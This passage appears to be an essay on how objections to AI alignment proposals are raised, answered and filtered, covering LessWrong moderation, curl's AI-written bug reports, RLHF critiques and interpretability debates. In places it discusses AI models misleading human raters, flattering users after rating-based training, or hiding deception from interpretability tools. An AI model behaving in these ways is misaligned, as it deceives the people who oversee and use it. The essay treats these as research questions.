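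Davis examined the comments and found them reasonable. In one, Achmiz noted that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had already joined. Davis defended that comment because readers might otherwise have inferred from Achmiz's silence that his position was weak. Readers make the same mistake about silent authors. A forum that lets authors exclude critics could prevent it for excluded critics by showing a notice in the thread.

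Author-level bans also let authors judge their own critics. Someone proposing an alignment idea could ban the person most likely to find a fatal counterexample while sincerely believing that the critic was just annoying. A site-wide ban takes the decision away from the author but removes the critic even from posts whose authors want the criticism. Davis is one of those authors. He once emailed Achmiz about a passage that readers had misunderstood, and after a long exchange he cut an analogy he liked because Achmiz kept pointing out where it failed.

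Some of the wider disagreement was about minor corrections, which one commenter on Davis's essay divided into two kinds. It is helpful to point out that a sum in a proof should start from 1 instead of 0, even if everyone can see that the proof still works. It isn't helpful to tell someone who says they need to fill their car with gas that they shouldn't pour it over the seats. Davis suspected that people who don't want criticism often describe helpful corrections as if they were the unhelpful kind. Critics could make this harder to do by saying that a correction is minor when they don't think it affects the conclusion. The author could then fix the error in a few seconds without defending the whole post.

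### Whether critics need work of their own

Before the ban, Habryka had compared Achmiz to a coach who doesn't play the sport but constantly complains about the players. In an earlier essay, Davis argued that a comment is equally correct whoever wrote it. He used one of his own mistakes as an example. He had implied that the continuous functions on the real line form a normed space under the uniform norm, which is the least upper bound of a function's absolute value. A commenter pointed out that some continuous functions, such as f(x) = x, are unbounded, so their norm would be infinite, and norms have to be finite. Anyone who knows the definitions can check this, so the correction would be just as valuable from a stranger or a computer program.

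Davis acknowledged that a commenter's record matters when readers can't tell whether a comment is right. Habryka responded that this is usually the case outside the most technical subjects. Responding to a criticism there nearly always draws the author into a long exchange, so the author needs some reason to think the critic will be worth the time, such as the critic having done good work of their own.

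Someone else suggested judging critics by their other criticisms, which are easier to evaluate than papers. Those criticisms seem to be better evidence in alignment disputes, since a person can be very good at finding counterexamples without ever having proposed a training method. A proposer could check whether any of a critic's last ten objections made somebody change a plan. Reading ten short comments takes a few minutes, much less time than answering even one objection.

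### What changed after the ban

The evidence about the ban's effects is mostly anecdotal. In July 2025, one LessWrong user predicted that losing Achmiz would make the site about 5% less valuable to them. In 2026 they wrote that its value to them had dropped over the past year, but they weren't sure how much the ban had contributed. Another person said they rarely took part in a different community, one they had liked for more than a decade, because Achmiz was active there.

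A better test would compare authors whose posts Achmiz used to comment on with similar authors whose posts he didn't. If Habryka's explanation is right, the first group's posting should have increased relative to the second's after August 2025. If Davis is right, the first group's posts should also contain more mistakes that nobody points out. That is much harder to measure, because somebody would have to find the mistakes. Comparing the whole site before and after the ban would be less informative, since LessWrong was also changing its rules on text written by language models.

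### Machine-written text on LessWrong

A language model can write a proposal, an objection or a reply in seconds, and LessWrong's rules try to make people spend longer than that. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI text and told established users not to post it with little or no editing. Its rough guideline for people using AI writing assistance was to spend at least one minute per 50 words. That is five times as long as a single reader would spend at 250 words a minute, but moderators had no way to check how long anyone had spent writing.

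The moderators replaced these rules in 2026. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put machine-written text in labelled blocks, including human writing that a model has substantially revised and machine writing that a human has revised. Authors can still use AI for research and light edits. LessWrong also runs posts through a detector and automatically rejects those that score above a threshold. The moderators extended this check from new users to established ones and announced that they would lower the threshold.

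When someone asks an author why they are so confident about a claim, the author may have to admit that a language model wrote the sentence and that they aren't confident. A proposer who lets a model write replies to 40 objections takes a similar risk. Every claim in those replies that the proposer doesn't hold gives critics something new to dispute, so each quick reply may draw more follow-up objections than a slower one would have.

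Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, objected that the rule treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a full draft, has a model tidy it in his style and then edits the result. He thought the policy as written would require him to label several of his popular posts as machine-written, and he expected readers to skip anything with that label. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and had all scored zero on their detector. But they didn't want to rely on authors' assurances, because even some users with high karma had misjudged whether they endorsed a machine-edited text.

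Other people on LessWrong worried that the label would hide good work. One argued that anyone who used AI to produce valuable alignment research would also have to persuade people to read it despite the label, which takes a different skill. A supporter of the label told them to look through the posts the site had rejected and consider whether allowing unlabelled machine text would improve it.

Asking people to declare their use of AI has worked poorly on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some authors declared uses that didn't matter, while others posted low-effort machine text below a statement that they had edited it substantially. In July 2026, the forum's moderators announced that they would try labelling posts automatically with a detector. But an objection may be only two lines long, which is very little text for a detector to classify, and a machine-written objection can also be correct.

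### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have dealt with many machine-written security reports. A security report resembles an objection to an alignment proposal, because somebody claims to have found a flaw and the maintainers have to work out whether the claim is true. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who has led the project for almost thirty years, repeats an estimate that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, so the maintainers can't safely ignore a report.

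curl used to pay for reports of real vulnerabilities. During 2025, language models let people submit plausible but worthless reports with hardly any effort, and the chance of a reward made this worth trying. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, described what Stenberg did about it. He added a form asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat. The project finally ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 because there were too many worthless reports.

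In March, curl went back to HackerOne, a platform for handling security reports, because GitHub hadn't worked well enough. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), published on 22 April, states that worthless reports were no longer a problem, although almost every report involved AI. Maintainers were confirming about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and a larger share of the rest identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years.

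Ending the bounty may have discouraged speculative reports, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Stenberg heard of the same trend from people working on more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Better AI tools probably account for much of the improvement.

Stenberg's workload didn't fall when the reports improved. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven new reports in one week in April, one of which described a real vulnerability. Several recent ones turned out to be about unclear documentation. By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, averaging more than one a day, according to a passage from Stenberg's blog quoted by Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*. Most were long and detailed. Stenberg was working more than ever before, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first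 time.

Many of the reported flaws were real. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. That fits the other figures, since one report a day with 15.5% confirmed would give about 57 a year. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that the release due on 14 October would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The project had moved the release a few weeks earlier because someone had reported a particularly serious flaw. If curl had rejected all machine-assisted reports, it would probably have missed some of these flaws, and attackers using the same tools could still have found them.

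### Whether checking has kept up with writing

Suppose a language model cuts the time needed to write an objection from ten minutes to one. Each answer still takes the proposer 50 minutes, which is now 50 times as long as writing the objection instead of 5 times. The proposer only has more work if critics use the time they save to write more objections. If they spend the same 6 hours 40 minutes as before, they write 400 objections instead of 40.

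| Time per answer | Hours needed to answer 400 objections |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 333 |
| 10 minutes | 67 |
| 5 minutes | 33 |

The proposer would need the same tenfold speedup as critics to write the answers in the original 33 hours. At curl, checking doesn't seem to have kept up with reporting. The maintainers receive four to five times as many reports as in 2024 and confirm about the same share, so they also have to reject four to five times as many.

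Alignment proposers may find it harder to catch up with objections, because an objection about how a future AI system might deceive its developers usually can't be checked by running code, as a bug report can. A language model can write such an objection in the style of a careful researcher, so good prose and a long argument are no longer reliable signs that somebody spent hours on it.

However, the number of distinct objections probably won't grow tenfold. Stenberg noticed that reporters using AI often send detailed duplicates of each other's reports. If 400 machine-written objections to a proposal contain only 20 different ones, answering those 20 takes less than 17 hours. Sorting all 400 by hand at three minutes each would take another 20 hours, so a language model could save the proposer the most time here. It can suggest groups, and the proposer can then check a few objections from each.

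Proposers can use the same tools before they publish. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes internet traffic, commented under Stenberg's post that his project was now finding bugs before outside researchers or attackers did. Some of the bugs were more than ten years old. He expected that clearing the backlog would take several exhausting weeks or months, and that there would perhaps be fewer reports afterwards. Another reader doubted that the work would ever end, because developers keep adding new bugs along with new features.

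A proposer could ask a language model for a hundred objections, merge the duplicates and answer the serious ones in the original post. Critics who later use a similar model will probably get many of the same objections, and the proposer can refer them to the answers. But if both models miss the same flaw, the proposal will look safer than it is, and someone will have to find the flaw without them.

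## Judging which proposals survive and why

If readers lose confidence in a proposal whenever its author leaves objections unanswered, a proposal that takes little time to defend will do better than an equally good one that takes a lot. Because of this selection effect, the proposals that survive a long public argument aren't necessarily the best ones.

### Two equally good proposals

Suppose two researchers each publish a training method with the same chance of working, and each has 20 hours to answer objections. The first researcher specifies the training data, the reward and the test the finished model must pass. Critics find 30 objections, which take two hours each to answer, so the researcher answers ten and leaves 20 unanswered. The second researcher describes only a general approach. Critics find ten objections, which take an hour each to answer, and the researcher answers them all.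 If each unanswered objection lowers a proposal's remaining credibility by 5%, the first proposal keeps 0.95^20, or 36%, of its credibility and the second keeps all of it.

The table adds two variations on the precise proposal.

| Proposal | Objections | Hours needed | Hours available | Unanswered | Credibility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, one author | 30 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 36% |
| Vague, one author | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
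| Precise, three authors | 30 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Precise, unpublished | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Adding two colleagues raises the precise proposal's credibility from 36% to 100%, even though the proposal itself stays the same. Keeping it unpublished has the same effect, because outsiders can't object to a plan they haven't seen.

Methods that companies already use have a further advantage. Their critics have to persuade a company to replace something that works well enough to sell, which is harder than persuading people not to start using a new method. The company can also repair small failures as they appear, whereas someone proposing an untested method can only argue that such failures won't happen.

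Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals like the precise one and 100 like the vague one, and half of each kind are sound. If the funder supports only those that keep at least half their credibility, all 100 vague proposals pass and all 100 precise ones fail. Fifty of the funded proposals are sound, which is no better than choosing at random. The funder has also rejected the proposals that would have been easiest to test.

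These advantages aren't always misleading. An idea may have three people working on it because two of them examined it and thought it was good, and a method in use has produced evidence that an untested one hasn't. Some of the 30 objections to the precise proposal may be correct. But many of them probably apply to the vague proposal too, and will become clear once somebody tries to build it.

### Retreating to an unspecified algorithm

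In 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for comments on his draft chapter about AI risk for a book edited by Nick Bostrom. He used a 2001 article by Bill Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they learned into more intelligent machines as their reward. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with this reward would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

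In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that the scenario contradicted itself because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is easy, and that the hard part is getting a system to classify them as its designers intended. Suppose the training data labels three human smiles as good examples and some dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad ones. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts smiley faces both fit these labels perfectly. The pictures the system meets later give it no evidence of which rule its designers wanted. He compared this to a story about an army neural network that was supposed to recognise camouflaged tanks but learned to recognise cloudy days instead. The honest model and the human simulator in the vault example present the same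 difficulty.

In the emails that followed, the two men argued about what Hibbard had proposed. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a "different algorithm" that somehow avoided the problem. Hibbard answered in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that he had never specified an algorithm. He was proposing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and he regarded it as a framework that many algorithms could implement, including some not yet invented. To refute him, Yudkowsky would have to show that the whole framework was inadequate. Yudkowsky suspected that if he said any extra ingredient was necessary, Hibbard would claim the framework already included it.

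Hibbard was defending a direction for research, which Yudkowsky was attacking as a design. Hibbard was right that the failure of one algorithm doesn't refute a framework. But a framework that includes every algorithm anyone might invent also includes unsafe ones, so his defence couldn't show that a machine built this way would be safe.

The exchange also shows how a clear passage attracts criticism. By 2006, Hibbard had given up the idea of hard-wiring the recognition of happiness, and he asked Yudkowsky to criticise his 2004 paper instead. In that paper, the AI would learn what counts as happiness from whether people agreed with its judgments, and would then learn behaviour that produced happiness in that sense. Yudkowsky thought the new version had the same flaw, but he kept the old quotation because nothing in the 2004 paper would make as much sense to an outside reader. He offered to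 add a footnote saying that Hibbard's proposal had changed, with a link to Hibbard's reply. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) still opened with the hard-wiring proposal, seven years after Hibbard wrote it and at least two years after he had given it up.

Yudkowsky also warned Hibbard that he had other work to do and might not be able to discuss the technical disagreement at length. Hibbard put a record of the emails online, so readers could at least see where the argument had stopped.

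Language models have since provided some evidence for Hibbard's prediction that a capable system would learn to classify things roughly as people do. Recent commenters on *Magical Categories* have pointed out that a language model readily recognises that tiny smiley faces aren't what anybody means by happiness. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an AI may understand what people want without caring about it, and that the difficult part was always making it care. Training a model to describe human values correctly doesn't settle whether it will care about them.

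### Soares's objection to a whole field

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) raised one objection against more than a dozen research agendas. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which AI capabilities suddenly outrun alignment, and he asked how each plan would keep working after that point. He concluded that at least nine approaches either assumed the problem away or were meant to avoid it. He thought four or five others were aimed at part of it or might help if they succeeded wildly, and that the rest would add a little safety at best.

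He wrote much of the post as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers. This was a quick way to criticise many people, and he apologised for not discussing the plans with them in more depth first. One reader said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imagined paraphrases instead of quotations. Another was glad that somebody had engaged seriously with so much of other people's research, which they thought was rare in the field.

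Many of the real researchers replied. The table gives some of their responses and what had become of each agenda by 2026.

| Agenda | Response to Soares | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI: training systems not to lie | Two co-authors said they had never offered it as a solution to the central problem | Still a goal for developers, with no method that guarantees it |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Christiano defended working on concrete difficulties one at a time, and another member of the project said Soares had misunderstood its aim | No accepted solution |
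| AI services: many narrow systems instead of one general one | A commenter said that Soares had misrepresented Eric Drexler, who proposed it | Companies have built general-purpose models and agents |
| Concept extrapolation: extending human concepts to new situations | Its author said that Soares had focused on a minor part of the method | Unproven for highly capable systems |
| Natural abstractions: finding concepts that any intelligent system would learn | John Wentworth said that Soares had described a side project instead of his main work | Unproven for highly capable systems |
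| Political agreement between developers | A later commenter thought events had moved in its favour | No binding agreement |

Most of these replies corrected Soares's account of an agenda, and few tried to show that the agenda would survive a sharp left turn. One of the Truthful AI co-authors accepted that Soares could blame him for not working on the hard part, but denied having missed the point. He wrote that he couldn't yet see the hard part clearly and didn't want to work on it too early. He thought that more truthful AI might help society solve alignment, and that the work might attract talented people who wouldn't otherwise think about it.

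Two other researchers disputed the premise. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considered didn't engage much with a sharp left turn, and said this was mostly because he didn't expect one. For both, the objection depended on a forecast. One commenter asked Soares what would change his mind, and suggested testing whether models' ability to learn from text in their prompts improves smoothly as the models get larger.

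Vague objections, like vague proposals, can be hard to refute. Another commenter noticed that each side was accusing the other of vagueness. Christiano wanted Soares and Yudkowsky to describe the problem more concretely, and they wanted him and others to describe solutions more concretely. Christiano didn't accept this criticism of his own work, because the Alignment Research Center was writing algorithms meant to solve the problem and then looking for cases where they failed. He said he would find the sharp left turn more convincing if Soares had first examined a range of plausible approaches, seen them fail, and introduced the idea to explain what those failures had in common.

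People still use Soares's post as a standing answer. *Wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* recommends it to anyone who works on alignment or at an AI company and hasn't read it.

The agendas in Soares's post had at least attracted a critic. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he had designed an AI agent and proved that, with one parameter set high enough, it wouldn't try to kill everyone and would still eventually match human intelligence. He admitted that the proof needed a strong assumption and that nobody could run the agent in practice. He was baffled that almost nobody in the community discussed it, and it wasn't in Soares's post either. The two-proposal example assumes that a precise proposal gets more objections. But a precise proposal that takes difficult mathematics to check may get none, and readers may forget it even though nobody has found a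 flaw.

### Training on human feedback

Hibbard's two-layer idea loosely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became one of the main ways to train chatbots. People say which of two answers from a language model they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly.

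In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed the weaknesses of RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They examined the human judgments, the reward model and the final training, and separated problems that better versions of RLHF might solve from those that need another approach. For example, people can't reliably judge answers to very difficult questions, and a model can learn to mislead them. A single reward model also can't represent everyone in a society whose members disagree. Casper and colleagues recommended combining RLHF with other safety methods and asked companies to disclose how they use it.

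OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it trained partly with RLHF, about eight months before the survey appeared. By then, companies had a commercial reason to keep the method whether or not anyone could answer the objections. RLHF turned models that merely continued text into assistants that followed instructions, and customers would pay for that.

Some of the objections proved correct in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Critics had predicted this kind of failure, but OpenAI was able to reverse the update within days and kept using human feedback. Developers have also added other kinds of training, such as feedback from AI systems and rewards for answers that a program can check.

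RLHF therefore survived because of its commercial use, and nobody had to rebut the survey first. Its survival is good evidence that it makes current models more useful, but weak evidence about the survey's most serious objection, that people can't supervise a system whose work they can't evaluate. Users notice when a chatbot flatters them and are annoyed by it, but they would keep giving good ratings to a more capable system that misled them successfully.

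### Interpretability after Segerie's critique

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI system. Neel Nanda, one of its best-known researchers, had listed many ways it might make AI safer. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) argued against nearly all of them. Segerie thought interpretability wouldn't help much with predicting future systems or checking them for deception, and that researchers had mostly used it to explain behaviour they already knew about. He also warned that it could help companies build more powerful models, and thought conceptual advances were more urgent.

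Segerie said he had deliberately overstated some of his claims so that readers could disagree with precise points. Nanda was among the people who gave him feedback on the draft.

Ngo strongly disagreed, calling this the wrong way to reason about new science because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a fair reply to anyone who says interpretability can never help, but it would protect almost any research programme from almost any criticism. It also gives a funder no way to choose between interpretability and another young field. Segerie had recommended alternatives, such as preventive measures against deception, but one critic in the comments complained that he had listed them without showing their value.

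Others wrote longer defences of interpretability research. Some critics argue that a model could hide deceptive behaviour so well that nobody could tell it from random noise, as with a well-encrypted message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such a model is possible but argues that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one, because what a network can learn gradually has a more recognisable structure. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* discusses the view that AI is a branch of engineering, in which results matter more than understanding. It accepts that any one person may reasonably hold off on interpretability research, but says they should still hope that somebody else is doing it.

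The research continued despite this. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that its two main goals were to understand sparse autoencoders better and to apply them to larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or an emotion.

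Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team then tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the network's internal activity, did better and took little compute. In 2025, partly because of this result, the team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

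*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well. Members of the same project, who had wanted the technique to win, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they repeatedly mistook promising results for a real advantage, which disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong alternative to compare against. Nanda, whose list Segerie had attacked, co-authored both negative results.

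These experiments changed the team's priorities after two years of argument had failed to. When a critic says a method has no use, its supporters can still imagine untried uses, but when an experiment compares it with another method on the same task, they have to explain the result. These researchers were particularly hard to dismiss because they had hoped for the opposite outcome.

The results covered much less than Segerie's critique did. Linear probes also read a model's internal activity, so one way of looking inside the network had outperformed another. Detecting harmful requests also didn't test whether interpretability could reveal a model deliberately deceiving its developers. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, regards DeepMind's announcement as the turning point but still sees promise in the technique. He discusses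 a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues in which automatically written descriptions of features seemed just as good for untrained networks with random settings as for trained ones. He takes this mainly as a sign that the automatic descriptions are still poor, and expects them to improve.

Researchers at DeepMind later argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field should measure its progress by results on tasks that matter for safety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this creates a new selection effect. Looking inside the model takes extra work, and people then judge interpretability against simpler methods that don't require it. Work that beats those methods will survive, even if it explains very little about how the model works.

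Comparing a method with strong alternatives protects researchers from fooling themselves, as the project's members found. But if research aimed at understanding takes ten years to become useful, yearly tests on current tasks will eliminate it in the first year. A funder could pay for both this research and work aimed at current tasks, and judge them separately, as long as the researchers seeking understanding say in advance what they expect it to help them predict.

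### The case for a harsh filter

Some people think alignment proposals should face a filter that would be much too strict by ordinary standards, because wrongly accepting a plan for controlling a very powerful AI system may be fatal, while somebody can later revive a good plan that was wrongly rejected. One commenter on Soares's post thought that in a more polite field, where everyone left everyone else's agenda alone, many people would waste years because nothing prompted them to reconsider. Another worried that alignment was acquiring a class of experts whose salaries and status depended on believing that their own work was useful.

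The argument is strong for some decisions and weak for others. Someone who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should accept a proposal when:

p > A / (A + R)

- p is the probability that the proposal is sound.
- A is the harm done by accepting an unsound proposal.
- R is the harm done by rejecting a sound one.

| Decision | A compared with R | Minimum p |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on the method to control an AI that could cause a catastrophe | 1,000 times as large | 99.9% |
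| Using it in a product that the company can withdraw | Equal | 50% |
| Paying for a year of research on it | One-twentieth as large | 5% |

The ratios are only illustrations, but they show why an objection can justify not deploying a method without justifying an end to research on it. The builder-breaker rule belongs in the first row, and a reader who applies that row's standard to research grants will reject almost every proposal.

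Rejected ideas sometimes come back. In his emails to Yudkowsky, Hibbard described simple neural networks without feedback as "certainly" inadequate for intelligence, and he didn't want readers to think he had proposed them. Much larger and more elaborate neural networks became the basis of nearly all leading AI systems because other people had kept working on them. An idea is much harder to revive if everyone who understood it has changed careers and nobody recorded why it failed.

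Critics of harsh filters reply that such filters can leave researchers with nothing to build on. Christiano advised researchers to choose the hardest difficulty they can describe concretely, work on it, and not become too pessimistic until they can see exactly where an approach gets stuck. Wentworth objected that describing the problem properly may be the hard part, in which case people who work only on what they can already describe will fail automatically. Another commenter preferred to work out a doomed approach in detail, because parts of it might be reusable in one that wasn't doomed.

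Soares wrote that if 200 people were working on "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas", he would start to think the odds might be favourable, even if he were pessimistic about them. If each agenda had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If critics eliminated all but five at random, it would fall to about 10%. But Soares complains that most existing agendas avoid the same difficulty. If he is right, they will mostly fail together, and adding more of the same kind will help much less than the calculation suggests.

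Judging proposals strictly does the least damage when reviewers reject a method for use but record how it failed. The Alignment Research Center's list of counterexamples was such a record.

### Checks for readers and funders

Someone comparing the two proposals from the start of this section can first ask how much time each author had to answer objections. Answering the precise proposal's remaining 20 objections would take 40 hours. At $50 an hour, that would cost a funder $2,000, much less than funding the wrong project for a year. A reader who can't pay for those answers can look at how many people defended each proposal and whether it was part of their job. If a company's method has an answer to every objection and a student's has answers to a third of them, the difference may only show that the company had staff to write the answers.

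A vague proposal may have drawn few objections only because it gave critics nothing specific to attack. To check, a funder can ask the author for one page that specifies the training data, the reward, and a result that would make the author give up the method. If critics then raise 25 new objections, the earlier lack of objections was very weak evidence that the proposal was sound. A funder can ask critics to be specific too. Someone who rejects a dozen agendas because they predict a sharp left turn should be able to say what they expect to see before it happens, or explain why there would be no warning.

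A lack of objections should not count in favor of an unpublished plan. If a company can't publish its plan, a funder can ask who outside the company has read it, how many hours they spent on it, and what they found.

A record of what happened to each serious objection also helps. A persuasive reply, an experiment and a successful product are different kinds of evidence, and people easily mistake a product's success for an experimental result. For each objection, a reader can check whether anyone has tried the method in a situation where it should fail if the objection is right. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't test the worry that people can't supervise systems whose work they can't evaluate, because most of its users can still tell when an ordinary answer is bad. A better test would give a model tasks that its raters can't judge but a separate group of experts can, and count how often the raters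 prefer a wrong answer.
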